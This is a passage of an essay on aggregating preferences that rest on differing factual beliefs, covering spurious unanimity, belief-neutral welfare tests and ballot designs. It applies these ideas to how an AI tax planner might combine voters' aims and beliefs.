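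Blesse and colleagues plausibly conclude that people value information mainly for reasons other than its effect on views about redistribution. But the message changed the expectations of only about one person in six. If support fell by 20 points in that group, it would fall by about three points overall, too little to detect reliably with the question about government information.

The survey also asked why an informed population matters for good political decisions. Democratic reasons, such as helping people participate and form opinions, were the most common and appeared in 38% of answers. Mistrust or scepticism appeared in 13%, and a right to information in 5.5%. Another 29% were miscellaneous, including replies such as "I don't know". Without these, slightly more than half of the answers gave democratic reasons.

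These results show broad support for making facts available, but they don't show that people would agree to have their own beliefs corrected. Someone can favour a public campaign because she thinks her neighbours are ignorant. Only 22% of the survey's control group signed up when offered a newsletter from the World Inequality Lab, a research group. Signing up for a newsletter takes more commitment than approving of a campaign, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but many supporters of public information evidently didn't want to receive it from this source.

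Someone may agree to hear a fact without agreeing to let a ministry change their answer. A survey about consent would have to describe the procedure and ask, for example, "If your answer depends on a wrong figure, may we count the answer we think you would have given?" It could tell a random half of respondents that such corrections usually raise taxes and the other half that they usually lower them. If left-wing and right-wing respondents gave opposite answers, and each side's answer reversed between the two groups, their consent would mostly reflect which policy they expected to result.

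Even if a large majority agreed to have modelled answers replace their votes, it isn't clear that they could consent for everyone else. Christiano holds that a majority may not vote away other people's democratic rights. A ministry could count modelled answers for volunteers, but replacing the votes of those who refused would take away their say.

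## How should an AI combine preferences that rest on different beliefs?

Counting everyone's vote equally can give a bad result even when the vote is unanimous. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, losing (which means dying) at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so to each of them the duel is worth

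0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

That is better than nothing, so both want to fight. But one will win and the other will die, so their combined welfare will be 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins.

The men agree to the duel only because each believes he is the better shot. The duel is worthwhile for each man only if his chance of winning is more than five in six, which can't be true of both. Economists call it *spurious unanimity* when people agree on an option only because they hold incompatible beliefs about its results. Gilboa and colleagues say that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, but they don't claim that society should ban it. An AI system that learned policies from votes would record 100% support for the duel.

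The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin coined the term "spurious unanimity" in a 1997 paper. In the published version, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some residents hope that the bridge will bring in enough foreign goods and people to end the old way of life. The others treasure that way of life, but they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses and expect only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group will be disappointed because their expectations conflict.

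Mongin criticizes the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. He argues that only the reasons behind a preference, not the preference itself, can give an outside observer a reason to act. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no grounds for building the bridge or for refusing to build it. This is a serious limitation for a finance ministry, which has to set some tax rate.

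Mongin also applies the argument to a case where nobody is mistaken. In this second version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group welcomes the end of the old way of life and regrets the gains to the poor, the other group feels the reverse, and both think the bridge is worth it on balance. Mongin still sees no reason to endorse their choice. I find this hard to accept, because both groups would get a result they prefer, knowing fully what it involves, as political coalitions often do. Agreement is suspect when it depends on conflicting beliefs, but not merely because people have different values.

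### Averaging tastes and beliefs separately

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if people agree on the probabilities, a society that respects their unanimous preferences must judge policies by a weighted sum of their utilities. Later theorems showed that this approach fails when beliefs differ. As Mongin explains, an observer who is rational in the standard sense and respects every unanimous preference must then adopt one person's beliefs or values wholesale. Under a slightly stronger version of this unanimity condition, known as the Pareto principle, no rule can meet both requirements.

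Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by requiring society to respect unanimity only about *lotteries*, meaning options whose possible results have probabilities that everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. The duel isn't a lottery in this sense, because the men disagree about the odds. They prove that a society meets this condition exactly when it combines beliefs and tastes separately:

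society's probability = *v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*P*ₙ

society's utility = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Here *P* is each person's probability for an event, *U* is each person's utility from an outcome, and the *v* weights add up to 1. The theorem assumes that society and all its members maximise expected utility. With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning, expects a total utility of −4, and rejects the duel.

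But the theorem allows the weights to be unequal, or even zero. A planner who adopted the first man's belief and counted only his welfare would satisfy the theorem and approve the duel. Extra conditions can make all the weights positive, but someone still has to choose them.

Mongin has a more basic objection to averaging beliefs. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two). Anyone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, the average is 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

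Something similar could happen with income statistics. Suppose official figures put the top tenth's share of income at 35%. One resident knows that the figures leave out hidden business profits, which add five points, and another knows that they leave out gains on shares, which add another five. Each estimates 40%, so their average is also 40%, but their combined evidence supports 45%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that the condition used by Gilboa and colleagues can require society to go against what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information. The remedy is to ask people for their evidence as well as their estimates, or to let them talk to each other. If the two people at the urn heard each other's answers, both would realise what had happened.

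### Looking for a belief that everyone could share

Differences in belief don't always make an agreement spurious. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe an inventor who thinks her company has a 90% chance of earning $10 million but can't risk the $1 million it needs. An investor thinks the chance is only 30%, but still finds it worthwhile to put up the money in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared either his belief or hers.

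The paper proposes that a change counts as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is also some single belief under which they would all prefer it. The investment passes this test, but the duel fails because no single estimate of the odds can give both men more than a five-in-six chance.

However, nobody has to hold the shared belief. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and consider putting it into a joint project. If the first of three events happens, she gets 3 units and he gets nothing. If the second happens, the reverse is true, and if the third happens, they get 4 each. Abigail is certain of the first event and Bart is certain of the second, so both want to invest, although either event would leave the pair with 3 units in total instead of 4. The project passes the test because both would also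 want it if they thought all three events were equally likely.

Gilboa and colleagues defend this by saying that if at least one of two people must be wrong, both may be. They admit that this makes the test sensitive to how someone describes the possibilities. Without the third event, the project would fail the test, and adding a remote chance of "eternal bliss" for everyone could let almost any bet pass. An AI system that searched for a belief to justify a popular policy would probably find one if its designers let it invent enough scenarios.

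The test also can't rank peace above the duel, because both men want to fight. It can only remove their agreement as a reason for the duel.

### Checking a policy against every belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, are willing to make that judgement. In their main example, Joe is 90% sure that a pillow contains natural down, and Bob is 90% sure that it doesn't. They bet $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner must replace it for $50. Each expects to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100, or $35, but together they will lose $50 whatever the pillow contains.

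A planner can see this without knowing what is in the pillow. In the *belief-neutral* test, she evaluates everyone's welfare under a single belief, then repeats this for every belief in a reasonable range, normally all the weighted averages of the beliefs people hold. One option is superior to another if it does at least as well under every belief in the range and better under at least one. Both the bet and the duel fail this test.

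The planner needs grounds to think that people's beliefs are distorted, since two friends who bet against each other might just enjoy betting. Brunnermeier and colleagues call the approach "collective paternalism" because it overrides what people want given their own beliefs, but only when those beliefs conflict.

Many choices can't be judged this way because they are good under one person's beliefs and bad under another's. If Bob thought that the pillow was poisonous and that destroying it would do the public $100 worth of good, the bet would be worthwhile under his belief and wasteful under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise planners not to intervene in such cases. That advice suits financial markets better than taxes, because keeping the present tax is also a policy choice.

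The test also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If everyone in a country believed that the top tenth receive 30%, the range would shrink to that one figure, as if it were certain. Brunnermeier and colleagues let the planner widen the range or exclude beliefs that she knows to be false, so how well the test works depends on what she knows.

One way to get a complete ranking is to drop neutrality. In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) studies a planner who adds up people's utilities, worries that all their beliefs may be distorted, and still has to rank every policy. The planner adopts one person's belief rather than any average of their beliefs. An average would be unreliable for comparing policies in this model because its weights would have to change with the policy. This is a further reason to doubt averaging, but the adopted belief need not come from the best-informed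 person.

Another approach relies on people's own uncertainty. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, apply the Pareto principle only to preferences that people would keep however they resolved the imprecision in their beliefs. A resident who thinks the top tenth's share is between 30% and 45% may be sure that she prefers a 25% tax to a 10% one, but unsure whether she prefers it to a 57% one. A ministry could count the first preference and ask her again about the second. Giving everyone the same range of estimates wouldn't guarantee a consistent rule. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes even when they all consider the same set of probabilities possible.

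### Three groups and one tax

These rules can lead to very different taxes. Suppose the top tenth receive 45% of income before tax, and the voters fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of voters | What it wants | What it thinks the top tenth receive | Rate it asks for | Rate it needs given the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Top tenth left with 25% | 30% | 25% | 57% |
| B | 35% | A 20% tax and no higher, whatever the facts | 30% | 20% | 20% |
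| C | 25% | Top tenth left with 20% | 45% | 71% | 71% |

The rates for groups A and C come from the flat-tax formula in the one-voter example, *t* = (*b* − *s*) / (*b* − 0.10), where *b* is the top tenth's share before tax and *s* is the share the voter wants it to have after tax. Group A has the same aim and belief as the resident in that example, and group C asks for 25/35.

Suppose also that each voter prefers rates closer to the one she wants. If all voters line up by the rate they want, the median voter is the one in the middle, and her rate beats any other in a two-way vote. Group B makes up the lowest 35% of the line and group A the next 40%, so the median voter belongs to group A.

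**Following stated preferences** gives a tax of 25%, which beats 57% by 75 votes to 25 because groups A and B both vote for it. Group A does so only because it has the figure wrong, and the 25% tax leaves the top tenth with 36% of income, far above group A's target. This is a version of the duel with a majority instead of unanimity. Mongin says such a "spurious majority" is familiar in Western democracies.

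**Correcting beliefs and keeping aims** gives 57%, which now beats 25% by 65 votes to 35. Some welfare economists recommend this approach in general. Mongin calls them the *ex post* school, because they judge policies by how much people would value the results and let the planner supply the probabilities. He objects that results are never final, because they have further consequences. Group A may want the top tenth to have 25% because it thinks a larger share would let them dominate politics. If so, its aim rests on another factual belief, which the ministry hasn't checked.

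Group A may also relax its target to 35% once it knows the true figure. It would then want a 29% tax, and so would the median voter. Groups A and B, three-quarters of the country, would prefer 29% to the "corrected" rate of 57%. The uncorrected rate of 25% would be four points below what the median voter wants. A ministry that guesses wrongly about Group A's aim can therefore do much worse than one that ignores the factual mistake. The small effects in most correction experiments suggest that this is a real danger, although some participants never took in the facts.

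**Averaging beliefs** gives a compromise that is hard to justify. If every voter counts equally, the average estimate of the top tenth's share is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 45, or about 34%. With that estimate, group A needs a tax of 37%, and the median voter is still in group A. (Averaging tastes as well would require knowing how strongly each group cares.) The tax would actually leave the top tenth with 32%, which is neither group A's original target nor its relaxed one. Under the theorem, the ministry could equally give all the weight to group C's belief, which brings the tax back to 57%.

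**The no-betting condition** requires unanimity, so its result depends on the current tax. If the tax is 10%, everyone wants to raise it to 20%, and they would still want to if they all believed the true figure, so the increase passes. Any further increase fails because group B objects, even though 65% of voters want a higher tax under either estimate. The condition screens out bad reasons for agreement, but in most tax disputes no proposal has unanimous support.

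**The belief-neutral test** needs some adapting to work with majorities, because its inventors use it to compare total welfare or find changes that benefit everyone. Suppose the ministry treats any value of *b* from 30% to 45% as possible, and rejects a rate if a majority would prefer the same alternative at every value in that range.

| If the top tenth receive | Group B wants | Group A wants | Group C wants |
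|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 35% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 45% | 20% | 57% | 71% |

Group A is in the middle in every row. Groups A and C always prefer 25% to anything lower, and groups A and B always prefer 57% to anything higher, so the ministry can reject rates outside that range. It can't choose between any two rates within the range, because which one the majority prefers depends on *b*. For example, groups A and B prefer 30% to 50% if *b* is 30%, but groups A and C prefer 50% to 30% if *b* is 45%.

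A 32-point gap doesn't help a ministry much when it is drafting a budget, and it is strange to stay neutral when tax records show that 30% is wrong. The test is more useful when experts disagree. If economists agree only that *b* is between 40% and 45%, the open range shrinks to 50–57%.

That calculation still assumes that group A's target stays at 25%. If the target rises steadily with *b*, reaching 35% when *b* is 45%, the rate group A wants stays between 25% and 29% as *b* goes from 30% to 45%. In this country, the ministry would learn more by finding out what group A wants once its members know the facts than by measuring the top tenth's income more precisely.

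### Asking people for their aims

An AI system could ask people for their reasons as well as the rate they want. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) set out to derive rules for chatbots from people's judgements, and they show why choices alone are not enough. In one case, someone compared two replies to a message full of nonsense words and said they preferred the longer one because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. An observer who saw only the choice could easily have guessed that this person wanted more detail.

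In Bell and colleagues' method, a language model rewrites thousands of such reasons as general principles. The system then groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. It also collects broader statements of values. People preferred the resulting rules to rules inferred from choices alone, but because the system added both reasons and values, the comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. For a tax, reasons would at least separate groups A and B, who make requests only five points apart but respond to the facts in completely different ways.

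Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, measure people's values without asking them to judge a particular policy, though they encourage respondents to keep in mind that public money is limited. In August 2025 they asked 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom to rate how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction, measured from 0 to 10, by one point from different starting levels. They fixed the importance of a rise from 2 to 3 at 100. The median rating was 80 for a rise from 4 to 5, 60 for 7 to 8, and 49 for 9 to 10.

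They summarise these answers by making the value of an extra point proportional to

*U*^(−*α*)

where *U* is a person's current life satisfaction and *α* measures aversion to inequality. If *α* is 0, a point is worth the same to society whoever gets it. If *α* is very large, only the least satisfied person matters. The estimate of 0.48 means that total welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction.

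So far, the designers of AI tax planners have made this kind of value judgement themselves. The question also leaves less room for factual mistakes than a question about tax rates, because respondents don't need to know what the rich earn or what a tax would do. They all saw the actual distribution of life satisfaction before answering, so we can't tell from the survey whether that information changed their answers.

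However, when asked whether the questions made sense, 21% of respondents chose "not at all". Their answers implied an *α* of about −0.1, which is close to treating every point equally, compared with 0.61 among people who found the questions completely clear. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. Dropping the confused respondents would raise the estimate, but it would also give better-educated people more influence over the country's values, because they found the questions clearer.

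The answer also depends on the method. Layard and Oparina compare their results with those of Cooper and colleagues, who asked 300 British adults to choose between gambles over levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 counts as 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in the direct survey but only about 2 to 13 in the gambles. Dislike of risk may explain part of the gap, because a person can turn down a gamble for her own sake without caring about inequality.

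For an income tax, this disagreement may matter less than it seems. Suppose a typical high earner rates her life at 8 and the average person at 7, and an extra dollar raises her satisfaction a quarter as much as his. With *α* = 0.48, a dollar for her is worth 0.25 × (7/8)^0.48, or 0.23, of a dollar for him. With the same invented values as before (*a* = 2 and *e* = 0.25), the simple version of Saez's formula gives a best top rate of about 60%. With *α* = 3, which is roughly what the gambles imply, the rate is about 62%. But if an extra dollar raises her satisfaction half as much as his, the rate falls to about 52% with the original *α*. The factual estimate affects the rate more than the value judgement does here, so even if the public chose the values, most of the decision would still be left to whoever estimates how much an extra dollar raises people's satisfaction.

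A welfare formula also does not account for group B's concern with the tax rate itself, apart from its results. A ministry that asked everyone about life satisfaction and then calculated the tax would ignore the main concern of 35% of its voters.

### Putting both policies on the ballot

The ministry could also let people choose between what they asked for and what the system calculates would achieve their aim. In the three-group country, every voter would see two options with their results:

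| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 25% | 57% |
| Top tenth's share before tax | 45% | 45% |
| Top tenth's share after tax | 36% | 25% |

If group A still wants the top tenth to have 25%, it joins group C and option 2 wins with 65%. If it has relaxed its target to 35%, it joins group B and option 1 wins with 75%. Because the ministry counts people's actual votes, it doesn't have to guess whether group A has changed its target, and it avoids the legitimacy problems that arise when a model votes for people. This also fits the advice in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) to use AI to discover what people might agree on, but not to make binding decisions or justify political outcomes after the fact.

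The ballot doesn't guarantee that people vote based on the facts. A member of group A who skips the table, or doesn't believe it, will still think that the top tenth receive 30% and that a 57% tax would leave them with only 19%, so she will choose 25%. Option 2 needs more than 25 of group A's 40 points to win a majority. If only half of the group takes in the figure, as happened with the plain text about the estate tax, option 2 gets 45% and loses, even if everyone in group A would have supported it once informed. Putting the options side by side tends to favour the stated preference when voters learn little. That may be the safer error, because it doesn't impose a tax on people who voted against it just because an AI judged them to be misinformed.

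Two options are also too few. A voter from group A who wants 29% has to choose between 25%, which is slightly too low, and a rate nearly twice what she wants. Choosing 25% would make her look as if she had rejected the correction, even though she accepted it and changed her preferred rate. Anyone whose informed rate is below 41%, the midpoint between the options, will choose option 1. The ministry could include several rates in between, or show people the results and let them write in any rate. If voters again prefer rates closer to their own, the median of the written answers would beat any other rate in a two-way vote.

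The labels can also sway voters. Calling option 2 "corrected" implies that anyone who chooses option 1 is making a mistake, which is unfair to group B and to anyone in group A whose aim has changed. Calling option 1 "what you asked for" favors option 1 instead. Neutral names would help, and the ministry could test several versions on random samples before the vote. If the winner changed with the label, the ministry would know that voters were too undecided for either result to settle the tax.
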